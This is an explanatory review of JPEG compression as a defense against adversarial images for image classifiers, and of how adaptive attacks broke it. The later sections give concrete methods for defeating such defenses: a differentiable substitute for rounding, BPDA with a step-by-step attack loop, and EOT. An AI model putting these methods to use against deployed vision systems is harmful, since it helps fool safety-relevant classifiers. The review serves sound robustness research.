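# JPEG compression as a defense against adversarial examples, and how it was broken

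## Why would JPEG compression remove an adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. A classifier (a model that assigns labels to images) labels the original correctly but gives the altered copy a different label, even though the two look the same to a person. Between 2016 and 2018, several research groups proposed compressing every incoming image with JPEG, the common photo format, and decompressing it before passing it to the classifier. This defense takes little computation. JPEG discards detail that people barely see. People also barely see the adversarial perturbation, which is the difference between the altered image and the original, so JPEG might discard it too.

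Early tests of JPEG compression as a defense looked promising, but attackers who planned for the compression later eliminated most or all of the gain. Both results are easier to understand from how the attacks change an image's pixels and what JPEG then does to those pixels.

### The attacks

An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it entirely, so researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a budget of 1 lets the attacker raise or lower each red, green and blue value by one. Many papers divide by 255 and write the same budget as 1/255. The budget doesn't limit how many pixels the attacker may change.

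Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest way to spend it, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓJ is the direction in which changing the pixels raises the error fastest. FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of that sign.

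A small perturbation can have a large effect on a linear model because the effects of changing each pixel add up. Suppose the model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. If there are n weights of average magnitude m, changing every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. As images get larger, ε can stay the same while n grows, and a 224×224 color photograph already has about 150,000 values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

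The other relevant attacks search more carefully. Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), takes many small sign steps, recomputing the gradient and clipping the image back into the budget after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran it from many random starting points inside the budget and found that the runs ended at very similar errors. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) has no fixed budget. It treats the boundaries between labels as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The L2 attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) minimizes ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ), where δ is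 the perturbation, f falls to zero once the model gives its highest score to a label the attacker chose in advance, and c sets the balance between the two terms. This is a targeted attack, which means it succeeds only if the model outputs the chosen label.

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest change that flips the label, so their images tend to sit just past the decision boundary, where a small disturbance can push them back. Even rounding the perturbed pixels to whole numbers slightly weakened the Carlini-Wagner attack, and where that mattered, Carlini and Wagner repaired the image by changing one pixel value at a time. Their attack also has a setting, κ, that pushes the image further past the boundary, but they left it at zero for their main attacks.

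### What the attacker knows

An unaware attacker has the classifier and its weights but does not know that the defender compresses the inputs. This attacker computes a perturbation against the classifier alone, so the perturbation may not survive compression. An adaptive attacker knows about the defense and designs the attack to defeat it.

In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier, but they tested the unaware case by compressing images that FGSM and DeepFool had perturbed without accounting for compression. In *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, Shin and Song criticized the early JPEG papers for not considering an adversary who changes the attack to counter the defense.

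"White-box" has a fairly stable meaning. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), a white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the defense, but not the random draws that a randomized defense makes at test time. Papers use the other labels inconsistently. Some call an attacker who doesn't know about the defense "gray-box", and others call the same attacker "black-box". Kurakin and colleagues use "black box" for an attack built without access to the model. Mądry and colleagues use it for transfer attacks, in which the attacker perturbs images against one network and tries them on another. Athalye and colleagues use it for attacks that don't use the gradient. An attacker who has all the weights but doesn't know about the JPEG step fits none of these three definitions. So a claim of black-box robustness means little unless the reader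 knows whether the attacker had the weights and whether the attacker knew about the compression.

### What JPEG does to an image

Compression and decompression together go like this:

1. The encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two color channels. Brightness is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue.
2. It usually shrinks the color channels by half in each direction, for example by averaging each 2×2 square, because people see fine detail in brightness better than in color. A color change that alternates from pixel to pixel averages out to nothing at this point.
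3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 values and subtracts 128 from every value, so that they center on zero.
4. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, running from a flat patch to a fine checkerboard. Apart from tiny numerical errors, this step loses nothing.
5. It quantizes: it divides each of the 64 frequency components by a step size and rounds to a whole number.
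6. The decoder multiplies the whole numbers by the step sizes again, reverses the transform, enlarges the color channels and converts back to red, green and blue.

(There is also some lossless packing between steps 5 and 6, which shrinks the file and has no effect on the picture.)

Written out, the component with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v, each from 0 to 7, is

C(u,v) = ¼ α(u) α(v) Σ s(x,y) cos((2x+1)uπ/16) cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

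where s(x,y) is the value at column x and row y of the block, the sum runs over all 64 positions, α(0) = 1/√2, and α is 1 for every other frequency. Quantization is then

D = round(C/Q)

with a separate step Q for each component. The JPEG standard, which ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, publishes, contains one table of steps for brightness and one for color. It offers them as examples only, derived from experiments on what people can see. The steps are mostly larger for higher frequencies, so fine detail suffers most.

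The quality setting q scales these tables. The widely used open-source library libjpeg-turbo multiplies them by 50/q for qualities below 50 and by 2 − q/50 from 50 upward (*jcparam.c*). Quality 50 uses the tables as printed, quality 25 doubles every step, and quality 75 halves it. At quality 100 every step is 1, the smallest the library allows.

### One block at quality 75

*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016), one of the first tests of the defense, used quality 75, the default in libjpeg-turbo. The standard brightness table has 16 for the flat pattern and 99 for the finest checkerboard. Quality 75 halves these values, giving steps of 8 and 49.5, and libjpeg-turbo rounds the second to 50.

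Suppose a perturbation changes every brightness value in a block by +1 or −1, with the signs chosen to shift the finest component as much as possible. Along each side of the block, the absolute values of the eight cosines add up to about 5.13, so the largest possible shift is ¼ × 5.13², or about 6.6. If the component was zero before the attack, the encoder divides 6.6 by 49.5 and rounds the result, 0.13, to zero, which removes that part of the perturbation.

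With a budget of 5, the same pattern shifts the component by about 33. The ratio is now 0.66, which rounds to 1, and the decoder converts that 1 to 49.5. The perturbation comes out larger than it went in.

A low-frequency change can survive compression. Adding 1 to every value in the block raises its lowest-frequency component by 8, which is exactly one rounding step. Rounding therefore preserves the change whatever the component's starting value, and the decoded block is brighter by 1 everywhere.

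A ±1 pattern can't move any component by more than 8, and 43 of the 64 brightness steps at quality 75 are larger than 16. In those 43 positions, a component that starts at zero always rounds back to zero, erasing the perturbation there. Photographs have many such components because most small patches contain little very fine detail. This is a large part of why JPEG files are small.

But a component need not start at zero. If the step is 49.5, a component at 24.7 rounds down to zero and one at 24.8 rounds up to 49.5, so a shift of 0.1 can change some pixels of the decoded block by about 12. Now suppose the step is 8 and a component is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples of it. A shift of 2 carries the component across a rounding boundary one time in four, and the decoded value then jumps by 8, so the average change is still 2. Rounding reliably erases small changes only where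 components cluster near zero. Elsewhere it erases some and enlarges others to a full step. Since a classifier adds up contributions from thousands of components, a perturbation that survives on average may still fool it.

### Two hypotheses about the perturbation

The arithmetic shows which perturbations JPEG would remove, but not whether real attacks produce that kind. The people who proposed the defense had two ideas about whether they do.

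One idea is that perturbations are concentrated in high frequencies. Das and colleagues described JPEG as a kind of selective blurring and reasoned that, since it discards detail people can't see, it should discard most of a perturbation people can't see. Shin and Song also noted that adversarial images sometimes show unnatural high-frequency components or scattered dots. But the FGSM formula has no term for frequency. The signs of the perturbation follow the classifier's gradient, so if the classifier relies on broad patterns, the perturbation can have broad patterns too. Taking the cosine transform of some perturbations would show directly which frequencies they contain. Dziugaite and colleagues suggested doing this but had not done it.

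The other idea is that compression makes a perturbed image more like the ones the classifier was trained on. Most image collections consist of JPEG files, so training does little to make a network behave sensibly on other images. Dziugaite and colleagues supposed that adversarial perturbations push an image out of the "JPG subspace", the set of JPEG images, and that recompression projects it back. Das and colleagues similarly supposed that natural images occupy a narrow region and that compression brings a perturbed image back near it.

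"Subspace" is a loose term here. At a fixed quality, JPEG's possible outputs form a grid of separate points, and compression moves a perturbed image to a nearby point, which may not be the clean image's point. The block that became brighter by 1 is still a valid JPEG block, one step along the grid from the original, so compression leaves it there. An attacker could therefore stay on the grid even if every clean image lay on it. In the experiment of Dziugaite and colleagues, the clean images probably did not lie on the grid anyway, because the researchers had rescaled and cropped each photograph before attacking it.

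As a control, they took the changes that JPEG had made to each adversarial image, scrambled their positions, and added them back as noise. The images stayed adversarial. So the location of JPEG's changes matters, not just their size, but this fits either idea equally well. They concluded that they did not yet understand why JPEG reverses small perturbations.

Das and colleagues also suggested that DeepFool changes color more than brightness, because it lost most of its effect on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images, at JPEG quality 100. Rounding does very little at that quality, but their encoder shrank the color channels at every quality. Their explanation is plausible, but DeepFool's perturbations are so small that almost any disturbance might undo them.

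### Rounding also hides the gradient

JPEG can also defeat an attack by interfering with its gradient, which has little to do with removing the perturbation. All the attacks described above follow a gradient. An adaptive attacker would naturally start by treating the compression as part of the model and computing the gradient of J(θ, JPEG(x), y). By the chain rule, this gradient is a product that includes the derivative of every step. One of those steps is rounding, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere.

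A rounding function's derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined, so the gradient backpropagated through it is zero for practically any image. FGSM changes each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it returns the original image. I-FGSM does the same over many steps, and PGD stays at its random starting point. Athalye and colleagues call the general problem gradient masking (an attacker gets no useful gradient from the defense) and the kind caused by operations like rounding "shattered gradients".

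A zero gradient does not make the image safe. In the worked example, the derivative at the starting image is zero, but the ±5 pattern still changes what the classifier receives. JPEG removes a perturbation only when the change never reaches the classifier. If JPEG just hides the gradient, a harmful change may still exist within the budget, but gradient-based search fails to find it.

An attacker unaware of the defense takes gradients from the classifier alone, where there is no rounding, so any accuracy JPEG recovers comes from disturbing the perturbation itself. That gain can be real and still show nothing about perturbations designed to survive compression. Against a naive adaptive attacker, JPEG both disturbs the perturbation and hides the gradient, and accuracy alone does not separate the two effects. Testing against an attacker with a usable substitute for the missing gradient can separate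 them. The substitute should not help if JPEG really removes every harmful change within the budget, but accuracy should collapse if JPEG was mostly hiding the gradient. Most of the later evidence on JPEG defenses depends on this difference.

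## How much accuracy did JPEG defenses recover in their first tests?

The early case for JPEG rests largely on four papers, posted between August 2016 and February 2018. Their headline results all come from attackers who didn't know about the compression. The papers used different networks, attacks and budgets, so their raw accuracies are hard to compare. It helps to ask how much of the accuracy lost to the attack the defense won back:

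share recovered = (defended − attacked) / (clean − attacked)

If an attack cuts a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 20% and compression raises it to 65%, the defense has recovered 45 of the 60 percentage points lost, or 75%.

### One network at quality 75

Dziugaite and colleagues ran FGSM against OverFeat, a network pretrained on ImageNet (a large photo collection with 1,000 labels), using every image in ImageNet's validation set. They then compressed each perturbed image at JPEG quality 75 and classified it again. OverFeat classified 58% of the clean images correctly.

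At ε = 1, the attack cut accuracy to 23% and compression raised it to 48%, recovering 71% of the lost accuracy. The benefit shrank quickly with larger perturbations. Compression raised accuracy from 11% to 26% at ε = 5 and from 9% to 17% at ε = 10, recovering 32% and 16% of the loss. At ε = 10, the average probability assigned to the network's original top label was 0.04 both before and after compression. Dziugaite and colleagues considered even these perturbations barely visible to an untrained eye, so they called JPEG "far from a solution".

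Their control with shuffled pixel changes left only 7% accuracy at ε = 1, well below OverFeat's 23% with no treatment. They didn't report accuracy on clean images with the same kind of noise added, so some of the drop may be ordinary damage from the noise.

In parallel work, Kurakin and colleagues perturbed 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of ε = 16 and counted how often various transformations restored the correct label. FGSM perturbations survived best. For iterative attacks, blur, noise and JPEG could undo 80% to 90% of the successful perturbations, even at this large budget. They had seen the same pattern in photographs of printed images, and suggested that iterative attacks rely on subtler changes that are easier to destroy. If so, a JPEG defense can look much better or worse depending on the attack, even at the same budget.

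### Training the network on compressed images

Stronger compression removes more of a perturbation, but it also damages the picture, and a network not trained on such damage makes more mistakes. Das and colleagues therefore retrained the network on compressed images, which they called "vaccination". They retrained an ordinary network at quality 100, used the resulting weights to start training at quality 90, and continued down to quality 20, producing nine networks. In the full defense, each network classifies nine copies of the image, compressed at qualities from 100 to 20, and the defense outputs the most common label among the 81 votes.

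They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on images of German traffic signs with 43 labels, which they rescaled to 48×48 pixels. The FGSM budgets were 0.02 and 0.08, or about 5 and 20 steps on the 0–255 scale if those budgets assume pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Images | Attack | No defense | 81-vote ensemble | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 82.88% | 83.19% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, ε ≈ 5 | 28.97% | 79.57% | 94% |
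| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 27.44% | 82.71% | Nearly 100% |
| Traffic signs | None | 97.83% | 98.59% | – |
| Traffic signs | FGSM, ε ≈ 20 | 41.00% | 73.37% | 57% |
| Traffic signs | DeepFool | 68.19% | 91.70% | 79% |

The CIFAR-10 result for FGSM is far better than OverFeat's at a similar budget, but the defense also replaced the original network with an ensemble of nine others. Das and colleagues computed every perturbation in the table against the original network. A perturbation made for one network often works less well on another, so some of the recovery may come from changing networks rather than from compression. They found that the attacks worked less well on the networks they had retrained at lower JPEG qualities. When they attacked each network separately, most of the others resisted the attack, but they did not attack the ensemble as a whole.

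The DeepFool result for traffic signs is also odd because the undefended network still got 68% of the signs right. DeepFool repeats its steps until the label changes, so it should leave very little accuracy. Das and colleagues had restricted both attacks to settings that produced no obvious changes to the images, which may have stopped DeepFool early.

They considered an attacker who has the classifier and has also learned about the ensemble. The defender could then switch to another mix of qualities, which they expected to yield "a completely different ensemble". Retraining is quick enough to make this practical. But the switch helps only if a perturbation that beats one mix fails against another, and they didn't test that. The perturbation might still work, because neighboring qualities produce similar images and all the networks derive from the same starting weights.

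### JPEG against four other transformations

In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues compared JPEG at quality 75 with four other ways of altering an image before classification. These were cropping and rescaling, reducing each color value to 3 bits, total variance minimization (discarding random pixels and rebuilding a smooth image from the rest) and image quilting (reassembling the picture from patches of clean photographs). They attacked ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, with FGSM, I-FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

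They measured a perturbation by its length relative to the image's, ‖x − x′‖₂ / ‖x‖₂, and ran each attack at several sizes, up to about 0.08. They multiplied the finished Carlini-Wagner perturbations by a constant to reach the larger sizes. The larger sizes matter because the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier may be easy to undo.

In the first test, the attacker knew the weights of the ordinary ResNet-50 but not the transformations. Averaging predictions over 30 random crops gave 40% to 60% accuracy, and total variance minimization and quilting gave 30% to 40%, compared with the network's 76% on clean images. Guo and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on transformed images and tested it on the same perturbations, which they had computed for the original network. Every transformation they retrained for gave much higher accuracy than before. They called this a black-box test,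 although the attacker had all the original network's weights.

Finally, they gave the attacker the retrained network, but still didn't reveal the transformation. JPEG and the 3-bit reduction were now "weak defenses", while the other three classified up to half of the attacked images correctly. Much of JPEG's gain from retraining must therefore have come from the attacker targeting a different network. The same doubt applies to the 81-vote ensemble, whose main results also came from perturbations aimed at a different network.

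Guo and colleagues concluded that a strong transformation should be random as well as hard to differentiate. Ordinary JPEG is hard to differentiate but has no randomness. (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later got through the random transformations too.)

### Shield

The next defense from the Georgia Tech and Intel group did make JPEG random. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *SHIELD*, compressed each 8×8 block of the image at a quality drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. Four networks, each retrained at one of those qualities, then voted on the label. The researchers tested this on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with perturbations computed for the original ResNet-50 v2. The main results, as percentages of images classified correctly, include:

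| Defense | No attack | FGSM, ε = 4 | I-FGSM, ε = 4 | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59 | 18.40 | 7.49 | 9.78 | 10.29 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 74.95 | 44.00 | 52.52 | 74.41 | 74.37 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 72.97 | 49.33 | 60.74 | 72.52 | 72.46 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72 | 55.81 | 62.43 | 67.34 | 67.32 |
| Median filter, window 3 | 71.05 | 51.06 | 60.09 | 70.42 | 70.44 |
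| Shield | 72.11 | 59.29 | 65.63 | 71.88 | 71.85 |

(A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood.)

Shield lowered accuracy on clean images by about 3.5 points. It recovered 85% of the accuracy lost to I-FGSM and 71% of that lost to FGSM, more than any single JPEG setting did. Its accuracy under FGSM fell to 48.63% when the perturbation budget doubled to 8. Shield was also fast, compressing all 50,000 images in 150 seconds. Plain JPEG took at most 107 seconds, and a median filter took at least 14 times as long as JPEG.

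The random blocks did not visibly improve these accuracies. An ensemble of eight retrained networks, each voting on an image compressed at one fixed quality, scored slightly higher than Shield at every budget, such as 59.86% against 59.29% at ε = 4. That ensemble had twice as many networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the random blocks. But the blocks were mainly meant to make the compression hard to predict for an attacker trying to account for it, and none of these tests included such an attacker.

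Das and colleagues also tested two other networks on images perturbed to fool ResNet-50. With plain JPEG, Inception-v4 had 79.00% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner and 71.00% under FGSM, compared with 80.2% normally. It is hard to tell how much JPEG helped, because they did not report the two networks' accuracy on the same images without compression. The perturbations may have transferred poorly even without JPEG.

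### Where the 94% and 98% come from

The February 2018 abstract credited the group's defenses with stopping up to 98% of gray-box attacks and up to 94% of black-box ones. Both numbers match the share of lost accuracy recovered under DeepFool. For plain JPEG at quality 100,

(74.41 − 9.78) / (75.59 − 9.78) = 98.2%

and for Shield,

(71.88 − 9.78) / (75.59 − 9.78) = 94.4%.

The higher number therefore comes from ordinary JPEG at its mildest setting, quality 100, without retraining, voting or random blocks. The labels differ because the attacker had the weights of the network behind plain JPEG but not those of Shield's retrained networks. The higher number is also a maximum, since the same setting recovered only 45% of the loss under FGSM at ε = 4.

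The version of *Shield* that Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues presented at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2018 dropped the 94% claim from the abstract and kept the 98%. A figure caption in that version gives 98% for JPEG and 95% for Shield, but these are shares "of the original accuracy", which is a different calculation (74.41/75.59 is 98.4%, and 71.88/75.59 is 95.1%). It credits a defense for images that the attack never affected.

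### Very small perturbations are easy to undo

JPEG at quality 100 barely compresses an image, yet it undid nearly all the damage from DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks. Das and colleagues attributed this to quantization destroying high-frequency noise, but quantization does very little at this quality, and their table points to a simpler explanation.

They tried 15 filter settings, covering JPEG, median filters and another smoothing method. Under either attack, accuracy with each setting was within 0.7 points of its accuracy on clean images. Even a median filter with a window of 5, which blurs images so heavily that clean accuracy drops to 58.48%, kept accuracy at 58.06% under DeepFool. It seems that almost any change to the image was enough to counter the attacks, and that JPEG performed best mainly because it damaged the image least.

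The sizes of the perturbations make this less surprising. FGSM at ε = 4 moves nearly every pixel value by 4, and the table lists its size as 0.0597. DeepFool's perturbations have a size of 0.0020, about 30 times smaller, so a typical value moves by roughly 0.13 of one step. An ordinary JPEG encoder accepts only whole pixel values, so rounding the pixels before compression may have removed much of the attack, though Das and colleagues did not test rounding alone. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) similarly notes that rounding each pixel to 8 bits can sometimes defeat an early attack that minimizes the size of the change.

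Das and colleagues knew that Guo and colleagues had used much larger versions of these attacks, but they did not enlarge theirs because the attacks are designed to find the smallest change that works. That makes the attacks a poor test of the defense, because an attacker who expects the image to be processed has no reason to stop at the smallest change. Das and colleagues could have raised κ to make larger changes in the Carlini-Wagner images, but they left it at zero because higher values took too much computation.

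The FGSM results are harder to attribute to rounding or added noise. A perturbation of 4 steps per pixel survives rounding, and at ε = 1 the shuffled noise that Dziugaite and colleagues tested did not help at all. Compression does weaken FGSM perturbations made without accounting for it, though much of the damage remains.

### A contest, and two attacks left untried

Georgia Tech and Intel also entered a simpler version of the defense in a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, where the organizers tested 107 defenses against independently written attacks with budgets of 4, 8, 12 or 16. The entry combined three JPEG qualities (90, 80 and 70) and came 16th. It did not use random blocks. Das and colleagues state in the February preprint that it did not use vaccination either, but in the conference version they state that it did.

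Sixteenth out of 107 is a respectable result, and better evidence than a test against standard attacks. But the competitors had to write attacks for unknown classifiers, and the ranking used average accuracy over all attacks, so a defense could rank well and still do very badly against one of them. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the winning defense averaged 95.3% accuracy but scored only 11.8% against the most effective attack against it.

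By the time Shield appeared, other researchers had published two ways to attack through JPEG compression. Shin and Song had replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth function and optimized over several compression qualities. Das and colleagues replied that Shin and Song had tested only 1,000 images and that their attack might not succeed against Shield's extra randomness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had run the real compression on the forward pass but computed gradients as if it left the image unchanged. In the conference version of the Shield paper, Das and colleagues argued that this approximation holds only at higher qualities, and that the result remained "open for debate" because the attackers hadn't reported which quality they used.

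Both objections were reasonable, but the paper didn't test them by running the attacks on Shield. Das and colleagues did caution that their approach was "not a panacea" and was not meant to be used alone. Georgia Tech was less careful in a June 2018 news release, which presented Shield as "a fast and practical way to protect AI" and used self-driving cars as the example. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) gave the attacker full knowledge of the defense, and Shield classified only 17 of 1,000 attacked images correctly.

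## How did attackers get through the compression step?

The two attacks that Das and colleagues did not try on Shield both get around the zero slope of JPEG's rounding step. Shin and Song computed their attack on an approximation of JPEG, while Athalye and colleagues used real JPEG.

### A substitute for rounding

Most of JPEG is already easy to differentiate. The color conversion and the cosine transform are fixed weighted sums, and shrinking the color channels is just averaging. Shin and Song therefore needed to replace only one operation, round(x), for which they used

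round(x) + (x − round(x))³

For example, x = 0.3 represents a frequency component at three tenths of its quantization step. True rounding gives 0, with a slope of 0. The substitute gives 0.3³ = 0.027, with a slope of 3 × 0.3² = 0.27, so the attacker can tell which way to change the component. The output is still close to that of true rounding, and the error is at most 0.5³ = 0.125 of a step, halfway between two whole numbers.

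The slope is close to zero near whole numbers and rises to 0.75 at the halfway point, where real rounding jumps. The gradient therefore favors components that a small push would carry over a rounding boundary, and gives little weight to those that JPEG will flatten anyway. (The substitute isn't strictly smooth, because it still jumps at each boundary, but the attack only needs a slope on either side.)

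With this differentiable JPEG in front of the classifier, FGSM and I-FGSM work as usual. Shin and Song used the differentiable version only to compute perturbations, then converted the finished images to integer pixel values and tested them against a real JPEG encoder.

Shin and Song's imitation doesn't round each quantization step to a whole number, cap it at 255, or clip the decoded pixels to the range 0 to 255, as standard JPEG does. Reich lists these omissions in a thesis on adapting JPEG to vision models, while crediting Shin and Song with the first differentiable substitute for JPEG. The omissions matter most under heavy compression. At quality 25 the largest step is 242, so the cap never applies, but at quality 10 it cuts some steps from 495 to 255. *Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) added the missing operations. On average, its version came 3.47 decibels closer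 to real JPEG than the best earlier imitation, which corresponds to a squared error about 2.2 times smaller.

### Why one quality setting is not enough

An attacker who uses differentiable JPEG has to choose a quality setting, which determines where the rounding boundaries lie. For example, if the finest brightness component of a block has the value 24, its step at quality 75 is 49.5. The component is then at 0.48 of a step, close to a boundary, and the substitute's slope is 0.71. At quality 25 the step is 198, the component is at 0.12 of a step, and the slope is 0.04. An attack tuned to quality 75 will alter this component, and compression at quality 25 will then erase the change.

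An attack tuned to JPEG compression can also be weaker without it. At quality 25, a small change that pushes a component over a rounding boundary can become a full step of 198 after compression. Without compression, the classifier receives only the small change. When Shin and Song tuned I-FGSM to quality 25 at ε = 1, accuracy fell to 12.9% at that quality but was still 62.2% on the same images without compression.

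Their remedy was to attack four versions of the classifier together, with compression at qualities 25, 50 and 75 and with none. If Lᵢ is the error of version i, they combined the gradients as

Σᵢ (1 − exp(Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ)) ∇Lᵢ

When all four versions are equally wrong, each gradient gets a weight of 3/4. If one version is already badly fooled, its weight falls toward zero, and the next step goes mainly toward fooling the others. A plain average would keep using part of each step on a version that was already fooled.

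Shin and Song tested this on a pretrained ResNet-50 with the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under ten-step I-FGSM at ε = 3.

| Attack | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Unaware | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| Tuned to quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
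| Ensemble | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

At quality 75, the setting in several of the early defense papers, JPEG gave little protection even against the unaware attack, which left only 9.5% accuracy. The adaptive attack made a bigger difference at quality 25, where accuracy fell from 44.2% under the unaware attack to 10.6%. The share of lost accuracy that JPEG recovered fell from 62% to about 14%. The remaining 14% may partly reflect the ten-step limit or the compromise among four versions, since the attack tuned to quality 50 left almost no accuracy at that quality.

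Shin and Song report in their abstract a success rate up to 691 times higher than the baseline. This figure comes from a targeted attack at ε = 7, in which each image had to receive one particular wrong label out of 1,000. Against quality 25, the unaware attack succeeded on 0.1% of images and the ensemble attack on 69.1%. The increase is large, but the baseline is only about one image in a thousand, and one more success there would have halved the ratio. At quality 75, the rates were 9.6% and 90.5%, a ratio of about nine. With ε = 9, success at quality 25 rose from 0.3% to 82.9%.

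Shin and Song tested only the qualities in their ensemble, so their results don't show how well the attack works at others, such as quality 60. Each added quality also requires another gradient computation at every step. In *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025) instead query the target system once per image and then search for a suitable quality. With the imitation fixed at one quality, their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 66.4% of the time against quality 80, but only 13.1% against quality 70 and 11.5% against quality 90. With the search, it succeeded 64% to 66% of the time at all three, but the average distortion rose from 0.068 to 0.121, making the change to the image more visible.

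### Keeping the real JPEG

Athalye and colleagues targeted a larger class of defenses. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that necessarily results from a defense's design, rather than masking that a network learns in training. Besides the shattered gradients that rounding causes, they describe two other types. Stochastic gradients occur when random changes to the input make the gradient from any single draw unreliable. Exploding or vanishing gradients occur when a very long computation makes the gradient uselessly large or small.

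Their answer to shattered gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense forwards, and swaps in a differentiable stand-in only when computing the gradient. Write g for JPEG compression followed by decompression, and f for the classifier. By the chain rule, the gradient of f(g(x)) is the gradient of f, evaluated at g(x), multiplied by the derivative of g. That last factor is the one that rounding sets to zero. If the stand-in for g is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, the factor becomes 1:

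∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

An attack within a fixed budget then runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, x′ = x.
2. Compress and decompress x′ with the real JPEG to get z = g(x′).
3. Feed z to the classifier and compute the gradient of its error with respect to z.
4. Apply that gradient to x′, the uncompressed image, by moving each pixel a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign. (For a targeted attack, move so as to lower the error on the chosen label.)
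5. Clip x′ back into the budget and the valid pixel range.
6. Return to step 2 until the classifier mislabels g(x′) or the steps run out.

*Feature Distillation* (2018) proposes a JPEG variant with quantization steps redesigned for neural networks. It writes the attack update as x* = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(DEF(x)))), where DEF is the defense.

There are good reasons to expect that treating JPEG as if it did nothing will work. The compressed picture has to look like the original, or the classifier would fail on clean images, so g(x) ≈ x by design. The decoder also multiplies by the same step sizes that the encoder divided by, and it reverses the cosine transform. If rounding had a slope of 1, these operations would cancel, and the derivative of the brightness channel would be exactly the identity. A slope of 1 is correct on average for components that are spread evenly between rounding boundaries.

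BPDA's slope is wrong for components clustered near zero, which is one reason it needs more steps. Suppose a component starts at 0 with a quantization step of 8, and each attack step raises it by 1. The first few steps don't change the decoded image. The true gradient would be zero here, but BPDA's isn't, so the attack keeps pushing the component in the same direction. When the component reaches 5, it rounds up and the classifier receives 8. Athalye and colleagues explain that each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter less when averaged over many steps. They ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations, compared with Shin and Song's ten.

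Compression researchers had already used the same trick to train neural networks. *Lossy Image Compression with Compressive Autoencoders* (2017) keeps real rounding in the forward pass and replaces only its derivative, because a decoder trained on a smooth approximation might learn to invert it and recover information that rounding is supposed to destroy. An attack that uses an approximation in the forward pass has a similar problem, since it may find a perturbation that fools the classifier behind the approximation but not behind the real defense. Athalye and colleagues found that using an approximation in both the forward and backward passes failed completely against one of the other defenses they studied and was many times less effective against another. Shin and Song's attack worked even though it used an approximation in both passes, probably because their approximation stays so close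 to true rounding.

Shin and Song's method requires the attacker to build a differentiable version of every step in the defense. BPDA with the identity only requires a working copy of the defense, so it also works on transformations that would be hard to imitate. However, its gradient contains no information about which frequencies JPEG tends to erase, so the attacker learns this only through the forward pass. Reich combined the two ideas by using true rounding in the forward pass and the slope of the cubic substitute in the backward pass, and found this more effective than a constant slope of 1.

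### Averaging over random transformations

Several of the transformations that Guo and colleagues proposed were random, and a perturbation that beats one random crop may fail on the next. Athalye and colleagues handled this with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which optimizes the classifier's average output over the whole distribution T of possible transformations t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

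∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))],  with t drawn from T

At each step, the attacker samples several random transformations, computes a gradient through each, and uses the average gradient to update the image. If the transformations are also non-differentiable, the attacker uses BPDA to approximate each gradient. The same procedure works against JPEG compression with a randomly chosen quality setting.

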